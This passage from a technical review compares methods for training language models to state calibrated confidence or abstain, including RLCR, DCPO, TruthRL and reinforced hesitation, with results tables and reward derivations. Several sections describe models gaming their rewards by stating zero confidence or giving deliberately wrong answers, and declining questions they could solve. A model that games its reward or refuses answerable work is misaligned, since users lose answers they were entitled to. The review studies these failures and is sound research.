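The comparison also needs several training runs of each method, with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs of each method leave the measured difference in accuracy uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, however many questions the test contains. Five runs give an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin. A one-point margin would need about 17 runs of each for the same chance. None of the comparisons of RLCR with a plain correctness reward described here comes close to this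 standard.

### Larger losses in search agents

The clearest evidence that RLCR's reward can damage accuracy comes from models that search for information. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started from Search-R1, a method for training a model to write search queries and answer from the results. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on two question-answering datasets, NQ and HotpotQA, using a local copy of Wikipedia, and compared the original correctness-based reward with several calibration rewards. The training data did not include SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions.

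| Model | Test | Search-R1 | RLCR reward | Brier term × 1/3 | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ | 43.1% | 22.3% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 27.4% | 24.3% | 28.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA-verified | 34.8% | 21.2% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ | 61.1% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 54.8% | 48.7% | 52.8% | 56.8% |
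| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA-verified | 40.7% | 24.4% | 40.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | NQ | 45.7% | 28.5% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 46.6% | 36.6% | 45.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA-verified | 42.2% | 33.1% | 40.1% | 41.8% |

The RLCR reward lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons, and the average change across all nine was a loss of 10 points. On SimpleQA-verified, Qwen2.5-3B lost 13.6 points, which is almost seven standard errors, so question sampling cannot explain the loss. However, each method appears to have had only one training run per model.

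Xuan and colleagues blame the loss on an overlap in RLCR's rewards. If the model states 0% confidence, it earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. If it does this for every answer in a GRPO group, the rewards are all equal and training doesn't push it towards the right answer. The proofs about RLCR still hold, since an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than a deliberate failure. But a model that starts stating 0% on hard questions may stop learning to answer them.

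The published calibration scores fit this account. For Qwen2.5-3B with the RLCR reward, ECE and the Brier score are identical to three decimal places on all three tests, which happens when nearly every stated confidence is 0% or 100%. On SimpleQA-verified both scores are 0.027 and accuracy is 21.2%, which implies the model gave a confidence near zero to about three-quarters or more of its answers. In effect it was declining those questions, and the results do not show how many it could have answered with a serious attempt.

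The margin-separated reward removes the overlap. At confidence *c*, the reward is 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *c*)²) for a right answer and −*β*₂*c*² for a wrong one, so right answers always get at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0. Accuracy averaged 1.7 points higher than with Search-R1, and the largest loss was 0.7 points. With live web search instead of the local Wikipedia copy, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points.

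This reward is more like RLCR than it looks. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ both equal *β*, dividing the reward by 1 + *β* gives RLCR with the Brier term multiplied by *β*/(1 + *β*). With *β* = 0.5 that multiplier is 1/3, which is another of the rewards in the table. GRPO's normalization makes the overall scale irrelevant, so the two would train a model the same way, except for the penalty for a badly formatted response. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ differ, a model no longer earns the most by stating its true confidence. With *β*₂ twice *β*₁, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best to state 33%. In practice, then, the Brier term should get less weight than correctness, and a new kind of reward may not be necessary.

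### Why Damani and colleagues found almost no loss

RLCR preserved accuracy in its developers' tests but reduced it in tests by Ma and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Difference | RLCR's developers | Ma and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | Yes, by Lee and Lee |
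| Difficulty | Mostly mixed or moderate | Includes two AIME sets | Partly |
| Prompt | Written analysis, then a confidence | Confidence only | Only at test time |
| Training length | Not varied | 120 steps | Not for RLCR against GRPO |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Removed | Kept | No |

The starting model alone does not explain the results well. Lee and Lee trained both Qwen models on Big-Math and found that RLCR lowered average math accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B. The loss was smaller for Qwen3-8B, even though Ma and colleagues report a clear loss for that model. The small AIME sets make both Qwen averages imprecise. For a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell much further, from 59.5% to 52.1%.

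Problem difficulty as an explanation fits the results of Ma and colleagues better, since RLCR lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy most on AIME. It also fits the theory that RLCR offers little reward for improvement on hard questions. But the Llama model lost accuracy on MATH-500 too, and no experiment has varied the difficulty of the training problems while keeping everything else the same.

The effect of the prompt is also unsettled, because Damani and colleagues removed the analysis only at test time, from a model that had written it throughout training. Writing about possible mistakes during training might help a model learn when to state low confidence. Ma and colleagues also limited responses to 3,000 tokens. A solution that ran over the limit would probably count as wrong, which matters most on long competition problems. Their paper reports average response lengths for GRPO and DCPO but not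 for RLCR.

Training length can greatly affect this kind of comparison. Pavlenko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a logarithmic score or the Brier score for the confidence part of the response. After 512 steps, the logarithmic version got 69.7% on MATH-500 and the Brier version got 75.1%. The logarithmic version reached 76.7% after 1,024 steps, so stopping at 512 would have recorded a loss of more than five points that further training removed. Ma and colleagues' 120-step comparison could be misleading in the same way.

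### DCPO

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Although their proof of this conflict does not apply to RLCR, the method they built on it is simple and worth considering on its own merits. DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) uses one model but trains its answers and its confidences on different rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. These form an answer block and a confidence block.
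2. The answer block earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in RLVR.
3. The confidence block loses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the accuracy of the whole group and the correctness of that particular answer (1 or 0).
4. GRPO normalizes the two sets of rewards separately, so each response gets one score for its answer and another for its confidence.
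5. A mask applies the answer score only to the answer block and the confidence score only to the confidence block.

The earlier group of eight answers had one right answer with 12.5% confidence, six wrong answers with 12.5%, and one wrong answer with 90%. RLCR gave each cautious wrong answer a score of +0.24 for the whole response, so training made its faulty reasoning slightly more likely. DCPO gives that reasoning −0.38, the same as RLVR. The group accuracy is 12.5%, so the confidence target is about 6% for the wrong answers and 56% for the right one. For confidence, the cautious wrong answers get +0.54 and the overconfident one gets −2.35. The right answer gets +2.65 for its reasoning and −0.86 for its confidence, which was too low.

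Group accuracy is a steadier target than the correctness of one answer. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, a single answer gives a target of 0% or 100%, while the accuracy of eight answers is usually near 40%. Including each answer's own correctness in the target teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question.

The absolute difference is an odd choice for this mixed target. Suppose the model gets 40% of its answers to a question right but cannot tell which. The target is then 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Because 60% of the answers have the 20% target, the model minimizes its loss by always stating 20%. A squared difference would instead favor the honest 40%. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, which the absolute difference is not. DCPO still had the lowest ECE in their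 comparison on Qwen3-8B, at 0.128 against 0.139 for RLCR, so this flaw may matter little in practice.

Ma and colleagues tested the separation by training a version of their method without it. Average accuracy on the five math sets fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is better evidence than the comparison of RLCR with GRPO because the test removes one component of a single method. However, the 3.5-point accuracy gap is less than two standard errors by the earlier estimate.

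Other results in the paper suggest how much accuracy can vary for reasons unrelated to the answer reward. Ma and colleagues changed the weight on group accuracy in the confidence target from 0 to 1 in five steps, and average accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%. The target affects only the confidence block's score, so it can influence answers only through the parameters that both blocks share. Either this influence changed accuracy by more than two points, which would mean that separation protects answers imperfectly, or two points is a normal difference between runs.

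### Blockwise advantage estimation

Pavlenko and colleagues developed a similar method, blockwise advantage estimation, but reached a different conclusion about RLCR. They also give the solution and the confidence separate rewards, and apply each only to its own part of the text. The confidence part includes the written analysis as well as the number, and they score it with the Brier score.

Pavlenko and colleagues' main addition is an outcome-conditioned baseline, which compares right answers only with other right answers, and wrong answers only with other wrong ones. GRPO usually compares each response with the group average. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, all with 60% confidence. The Brier penalty is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, so the average is 0.26. GRPO therefore rewards the confidence block after a right answer and penalizes it after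 a wrong one, even though every response gave the same confidence. With the outcome-conditioned baseline, the confidence block gets a score of zero in all eight responses. The method works poorly when a group has very few right or very few wrong answers, so they used groups of 32.

| Model | Test | RLCR | Blockwise, outcome-conditioned | Blockwise, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
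| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME23–25 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 68.7% | 67.9% | 66.4% |

If RLCR's combined reward lowered accuracy by three or four points, separating the rewards should have recovered most of that loss, but it recovered almost none, even on the hard AIME problems. The comparison has no model trained on correctness alone, so both methods might have lost accuracy for some other reason. The result is still evidence against the claim that combining the rewards always lowers accuracy substantially. These runs were longer than those of Ma and colleagues (512 steps for the 7B model and 1,024 for the 3B one) and did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

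Training answers and confidence separately has a clearer advantage when the reward would otherwise encourage deliberately wrong answers. When Pavlenko and colleagues replaced RLCR's Brier term with a logarithmic score, training often produced a model that refused to answer and stated very low confidence. Using the same logarithmic score with separate blocks gave 76.7% accuracy on MATH-500 and an ECE of 0.03. The answer block gets no reward for well-judged confidence, so the model cannot raise its reward by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. Developers can therefore choose a confidence score without checking whether it meets Tan and colleagues' condition.

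### Supervised training before or after reinforcement learning

Developers can also leave the reinforcement learning unchanged and correct the model's confidence afterwards. Xie and colleagues do this with supervised fine-tuning, and they found that the effect on accuracy depends heavily on the training texts. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, its accuracy there fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Training on someone else's solutions changes how the model reasons, while training on its own mostly reinforces what it already does.

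The repaired model was slightly more accurate on average than one trained with GRPO on the same data, though less accurate on TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues trained the repaired model with supervised learning, and both models started from a released model whose developers had already used reinforcement learning. They did not repair their own GRPO model, so the experiment did not measure how much of a particular run's accuracy gain would remain after repair.

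Ma and colleagues had less success with calibration as a later stage. After 120 steps of GRPO, they trained the model for 80 more on the Brier score alone. In an ablation that is probably this run, accuracy was 56.3%, against 60.8% for DCPO. A Brier score applied to the whole response can reward wrong answers, which may explain the loss. Bani-Harouni and colleagues designed their method, ReDoubt, to avoid this by no longer training the reasoning once it starts tuning the confidence.

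Wang and colleagues put the supervised stage before reinforcement learning instead. Models rarely state low confidence and so cannot learn when to use it, and their method, CalibSFT, is meant to fix this. They sample 50 answers to each training question and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They select equal numbers of responses at each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from every response, but the reasoning and answer only from correct ones.

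They tried this stage with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, and report better calibration with comparable accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Damani and colleagues' supervised warm-up, however, lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by 7.1 points. The two stages differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results, but limiting the reasoning examples to correct solutions is a sensible precaution.

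### Adding a classifier

A separate classifier can compute confidence without changing the model's answers, but it requires training and running a second model, and how well it works depends on its design. Ma and colleagues used a small network that took the probabilities of likely tokens as input. It kept GRPO's 60.4% accuracy but had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575. Using the probability of the response as the confidence, with no classifier, did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.248 and an AUROC of 0.749. Ma and colleagues conclude that calibration after training is not enough, but their classifier is a weak example of the approach because it did worse than the raw probability.

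Classifiers did better in other tests, at least on familiar tasks. Lee and Lee's classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on math, at 0.72 against 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 against 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar tasks its AUROC was lower than RLCR's, at 0.51 against 0.54 and 0.57 against 0.66 for the same two models. Damani and colleagues' classifiers showed the same weakness on unfamiliar tasks.

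Because a separate classifier leaves the answers unchanged, it also keeps any accuracy loss caused by ordinary RLVR. On Lee and Lee's unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B with a classifier kept RLVR's 47.2% accuracy, below the original model's 51.4%, while RLCR reached 51.0%. A classifier is a safer way to protect accuracy than RLCR if the model will mostly get questions like its training data, but developers would need to test both if it will get many other kinds of question.

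## Abstention rewards and the loss of answered questions

Training a model to say "I don't know" removes some correct answers along with the wrong ones, so its correct-answer rate can fall even if its ability is unchanged. The number of correct answers lost per error avoided is more informative, as is whether the model can still give the missing answers when it has to. In the main experiments, models were usually much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. One research group also measured accuracy with every question answered and found no clear loss.

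### The price of a threshold

The abstention reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. If λ is the penalty for an error, then *t* = λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 80 of them and a 30% chance on the other 20. If it answers them all, it can expect 78 right answers and 22 wrong ones. With *t* = 0.5, it should decline the 20 harder questions, which loses 6 right answers and avoids 14 errors. Its correct-answer rate falls from 78% to 72%, while its selective accuracy rises from 78% to 90%. The correct-answer rate falls even though the model is perfectly calibrated, because it cannot tell which 6 of the 20 it would get right. The rate can hold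 steady only if the model would have got every declined question wrong, or if training also improves its other answers.

Here the model loses 6 correct answers to avoid 14 errors, or 0.43 correct answers per error avoided. Declining 20 of the 100 questions at random would, on average, lose 15.6 correct answers and avoid 4.4 errors, a ratio of 3.5. With random abstention, this ratio equals the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so it is higher for more accurate models.

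The penalty λ also sets an upper limit on the number of correct answers lost per error avoided. Declining a question exactly at the threshold loses *t*/(1 − *t*) = λ correct answers per error avoided, and declining a question below it loses fewer. A calibrated model that declines only questions below the threshold therefore loses fewer than λ correct answers per error avoided. A ratio above λ means that the model is abstaining too often or that training has made its answers worse.

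The ratio needs to be read alongside coverage, because it moves towards the ratio for random abstention as a model declines more questions, however well the model chooses which ones to decline. A model that declines every question has exactly the random ratio.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The control used the same training but gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. The study trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question-answering datasets, with and without retrieved documents.

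GRPO can teach the threshold without the model stating a confidence. Suppose a group has one right answer, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers. The average reward is −0.625, so after normalization the right answer scores +2.33, the abstention +0.90 and each wrong answer −0.54. Under the 1/0 reward, the abstention would have scored −0.38. In general, training makes abstention more common on a question when the share of the model's attempted answers that are right is below *t*. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a correct response penalizes abstention, but with their reward this happens only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

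The table gives the percentages of right, declined and wrong answers, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, using the control as the baseline.

| Model | Before training | Control | TruthRL | Correct lost per error avoided | Random declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
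| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 / 14.9 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Llama3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

In every row, the TruthRL model gives up far fewer correct answers per error avoided than it would by declining questions at random. But its correct-answer rate is 5.7 to 10.3 points lower than that of the control, which shows what the same training could have achieved. Wei and colleagues say that TruthRL increases accuracy, particularly with retrieved documents. That is true of Llama with documents when the baseline is the model before training.

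The ratio can also be low even when a large share of correct answers is lost. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, Llama with documents loses only 0.19 correct answers per error avoided. But the control answers 26.1% of these questions correctly, and TruthRL reduces that to 15.0%, a loss of more than two-fifths of the correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

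| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% loses 0.15 correct answers for each error avoided, and raising it from 50% to 75% loses 1.7. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. However, they judge the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same score that the zero reward trains for. If an error did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 would be the best of the three.

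### Reinforced hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions.

| Test | λ | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Correct lost per error avoided |
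|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | baseline |
| MATH | 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.17 |
| MATH | 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| MATH | 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 1.07 |
| MATH | 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 2.95 |
| MedMCQA | 0 | 0% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | baseline |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 50% | 31.9% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 66.7% | 15.9% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
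| MedMCQA | 5 | 83.3% | 6.3% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 0.89 |

Declining questions at random would lose 7.7 correct answers per error avoided on MATH and 1.0 on MedMCQA. The math model with λ = 1 does far better than random, losing only 0.17 correct answers per error avoided. It removes almost half the errors and loses less than one point of correct answers. Part of the drop in errors came from better formatting, since badly formatted answers count as wrong and fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Excluding them raises the ratio from 0.17 to about 0.23.

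Each increase in the penalty brings less benefit. On MATH, going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 loses 1.8 points of correct answers and avoids 0.2 points of errors. That is about nine correct answers lost per error avoided, while a penalty of 2 justifies losing at most two. The exact ratio is unreliable because 0.2 points is only about five problems. But a user for whom λ is 2 would gain nothing here by choosing the model trained with that penalty over the one trained with λ = 1.

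The medical model is much weaker, and it loses over a third of its correct answers at λ = 1. It declines 93% of the questions at λ = 5 and almost all of them at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the 90.9% threshold is above the best selective accuracy that any of their medical models reached, so declining nearly everything is close to the right policy for a model this weak.

Mohamadi and colleagues also measured over-abstention. For each trained model, they took the questions it declined in at least half of 16 attempts and checked how often the λ = 0 model answered them correctly.

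| Test | λ | Questions declined | λ = 0 model's accuracy on them | λ = 0 model's accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 88.5% |
| MATH | 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 88.5% |
| MATH | 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 88.5% |
| MATH | 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 88.5% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 2,020 | 37.6% | 50.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 3,448 | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| MedMCQA | 5 | 3,958 | 47.6% | 50.1% |

In every row, accuracy on the declined questions is below the model's threshold, so declining them was right on average, though some individual decisions were wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues list five logic puzzles that the λ = 0 model usually solved and the λ = 10 model usually declined. The λ = 0 model solved three of them in at least 98% of attempts, well above the λ = 10 model's threshold of 90.9%, yet the λ = 10 model declined them in 69% to 78% of attempts. The λ = 0 model solved the other two in 87.5% and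 85.9% of attempts, so declining those was correct at that penalty. Because these five puzzles were chosen as examples, they cannot show how common such mistakes are.

High penalties can also disrupt training. On the same puzzles, the λ = 10 model declined 97% of the easy ones around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. The λ = 20 model ended up declining everything. This state is hard to leave because if every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are zero and the model has no successful answer to learn from.

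### Withheld answers and lost ability

Telling the two apart requires a forced-answer test, which makes the model trained with abstention rewards answer every question and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on correctness alone.

Wei and colleagues' main results do not include this test, so they don't show why TruthRL gives fewer correct answers than the control. One of their baselines shows that the share of declined questions can be misleading. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to give the reference answer, or to say "I don't know" when 256 attempts at a training question have all failed. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91.3% of GSM8K's school math problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Most of this drop may be lost ability rather than caution, because ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, without the "I don't know" labels, produced a model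 that declined nothing and still got only 16.3% right. TruthRL got 84.6% right on GSM8K and declined 2.7%.

Mohamadi and colleagues did not forbid abstention either, but their figures allow a partial check of whether withheld answers explain the loss. The λ = 10 math model declined 878 of 2,538 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75.2% of those right. Withholding these answers should lower the correct-answer rate by 26.0 points, and it fell by 25.6. For the medical model with λ = 1, the expected and actual falls are both 18.2 points. Withheld answers can thus account for the whole loss, which suggests that training did little harm to the answers the models still gave. The check does not establish whether these models could have answered the declined questions as well as the λ = 0 model did.

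The λ = 1 model kept its ability to solve many of the puzzles it first declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each logic puzzle until the model gave an answer, up to 64 times, its correct-answer rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Repeated attempts give the model a better chance than a forced answer would, though, because it can keep declining until one line of reasoning works. Extra attempts also helped the λ = 0 model, whose accuracy rose from about 84% in a single attempt to 88% when the most common of many answers was used.

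How researchers forbid abstention also affects measured accuracy. Of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". On one puzzle, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but stopped just before the solution. If researchers demanded an answer at that point, the model would guess and look less able than it is. Telling it at the start to answer every question would make it more likely to finish the reasoning.

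A full forced-answer comparison comes from ByteDance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried three strategies on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with training on math problems:

- Explicit risk thresholding states a threshold in the prompt and uses the abstention reward for that threshold.
- Verbalized confidence applies a cut-off to the confidence that the model states with each answer.
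- Critic value takes the confidence from the critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict the reward.

With verbalized confidence or critic value, the model answers every question, so its accuracy before any cut-off is applied is forced-answer accuracy. The table compares both methods with PPO trained on correctness alone.

| Training | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
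| Correctness only | 36.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Verbalized confidence, Brier reward | 39.5% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Verbalized confidence, logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Critic value | 38.7% | 70.2% | 62.7% |

The changes range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.0. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems and the AIME sets are even smaller, so a loss of a few points could go undetected. Wu and colleagues describe the critic-value model as using ordinary PPO to produce its answers, yet it scores 2.6 points above the PPO baseline on BeyondAIME, which gives an idea of the noise.

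Their Brier reward has the same formula as RLCR's, so this is another test of RLCR's reward by a different group, and they found no loss. They trained with PPO instead of GRPO, so the result does not directly contradict the losses that Ma and colleagues reported.

With a 50% cut-off on BeyondAIME, 78.2% of the Brier model's responses were either correct and accepted or wrong and rejected. Even if the remaining 21.8% were all correct answers that the cut-off rejected, the model would lose only 0.36 correct answers per error avoided, compared with 0.65 if answers were rejected at random.

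### One model for several risk levels

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers suits only users for whom errors are about as serious as that penalty implies. In principle, stating a confidence threshold in the prompt removes this limit. A student could ask for a best guess, while a pharmacist could ask for an answer only above 95% confidence, and the same model would answer a larger share of the student's questions.

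Wu and colleagues' first strategy drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training example and stated it in the prompt. It failed on AIME 2024, where the share of questions the model declined barely changed with the stated threshold. The model declined questions even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues had a little more success with five penalties from 0 to 10. Their model declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but the rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. They suggest that the model learned a policy for the average penalty and only partly adjusted to the stated one.

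The same explanation would also explain Wu and colleagues' worse result. The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) is 99 at a threshold of 99% and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so its average over all thresholds is infinite. A model that ignored the prompt would therefore score best by declining every question. GRPO's normalization limits the size of each update, which may be why the model still answered some questions.

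Verbalized confidence avoids this problem. For each threshold *t*, Wu and colleagues rescale the reward to 1 for a right answer, 2*t* − 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This limits the penalty for an error without changing the best decision at any threshold. Averaging the rescaled reward over all thresholds gives RLCR's reward, so the model is never given a threshold, and the user applies one to the model's stated confidence afterwards.

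To test how much performance is lost in gaining this flexibility, Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on the same MATH problems. With no cut-off, it got 88.7% right, against 88.5% for the model trained on correctness alone, so here too RLCR did not reduce accuracy. The table compares its results at different cut-offs with those of the model trained for each penalty.

| λ | Cut-off | RLCR right | RLCR wrong | Separate model right | Separate model wrong |
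|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% |

The RLCR model did almost as well as the separate models at a 50% confidence threshold, but at 90.9% its share of right answers was 20 points lower, with nearly the same error rate. Its results at 66.7% and 83.3% were almost identical, which means it rarely stated a confidence between those values. The separate models kept more right answers at strict thresholds, but this required training and storing one model for each penalty.

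Those models can also be combined in a cascade, which gives each question to the most cautious model first and passes any it declines to the next most cautious. On MATH, a cascade through the models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.53 model calls per question. The λ = 0 model alone also got 88.5% right but got 11.4% wrong, so the cascade made about two-fifths fewer errors without losing correct answers. Majority voting with the λ = 0 model, using four calls per question, got more right than the cascade (90.2%) but also more wrong (9.7%).

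### The argument against accuracy-only scoring

Most benchmarks count an abstention as an error, so a model that gives up a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones gets a lower score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a main reason models still guess. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms as well as finished models, and if the scores treat abstentions this way, each choice favors guessing. In their view, adding a few hallucination benchmarks would not help much, because the main leaderboards would still reward guesses.

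They illustrate the problem with a procedure that needs no training. A model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they do not. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, this lowered the correct-answer rates of four commercial models by 3 to 13 percentage points and their error rates by 10 to 32 points. Calculated from the rounded scores, the models lost 0.2 to 0.5 correct answers per error avoided, whereas declining at random would have lost 1.0 to 2.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the procedure for all four models.

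Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A benchmark can repeat its questions at several thresholds, including zero, where the model is told to give its best guess. With open rubrics, the two-answer procedure improved the scores of all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. At zero penalty, however, they changed the procedure to pick the better of the two answers and never decline, so the improvement there is not evidence about abstention.

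The zero-penalty prompt also works as a forced-answer test. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right when the prompt did not mention scoring and 46% when it told the model to guess, so the model had abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. GPT-5-mini scored slightly below o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA but above it once the prompt stated the rubric.

The main objection to abstention training is that it discards useful answers. Wei and colleagues say earlier methods can become too conservative and sacrifice correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues accept that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy. The objection is strongest when users can easily check an answer. A programmer who can run a suggested fix in a few seconds loses little if it fails and may gain a lot if it works, so λ is close to zero and almost any attempt is worth having. An error does far more harm to someone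 who would need an expert to check the answer.

Open rubrics address this objection in principle, because a user who would lose little from a wrong answer can ask for a guess. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold and that attempts to train models to follow one have worked poorly. If users don't state a threshold, the developer has to choose one for everybody.

Declining is also a crude way to express doubt when only one step of a long answer is uncertain. Wu and colleagues trained versions of their model to give the full solution with a confidence for each step, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps. On BeyondAIME, the better version's step confidences had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.62 before training. A user would still see every answer, right or wrong, and have to decide what to do with the highlighted steps.

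## Tests of trained models at fixed risk and fixed coverage

If a model states a confidence with every answer, researchers can test it at any level of risk or coverage instead of at one built-in cut-off. Rodriguez and Rohrbach ran the broadest such test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either Big-Math or HotpotQA with their method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), and compared it with eight baselines. On math, CARE and the baseline RLCR both get 73.1% right when they answer every question. If at most 5% of answers may be wrong, CARE can answer 42.4% of the questions and RLCR only 0.8%.

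### How CARE computes its reward

RLCR compares each stated confidence with whether that one answer was right. CARE also compares it with the confidences of other answers, including answers to other questions:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 12 math questions and gives a confidence for each. These 384 answers form a pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by confidence. For each of seven risk limits from 0% to 25%, it finds the largest group of most confident answers whose error rate is within the limit. The lowest confidence in the group becomes the threshold for that limit.
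3. At each limit, an answer gains or loses the squared distance between its confidence and the threshold. A right answer gains if it is above the threshold and loses if it is below, and a wrong answer does the opposite.
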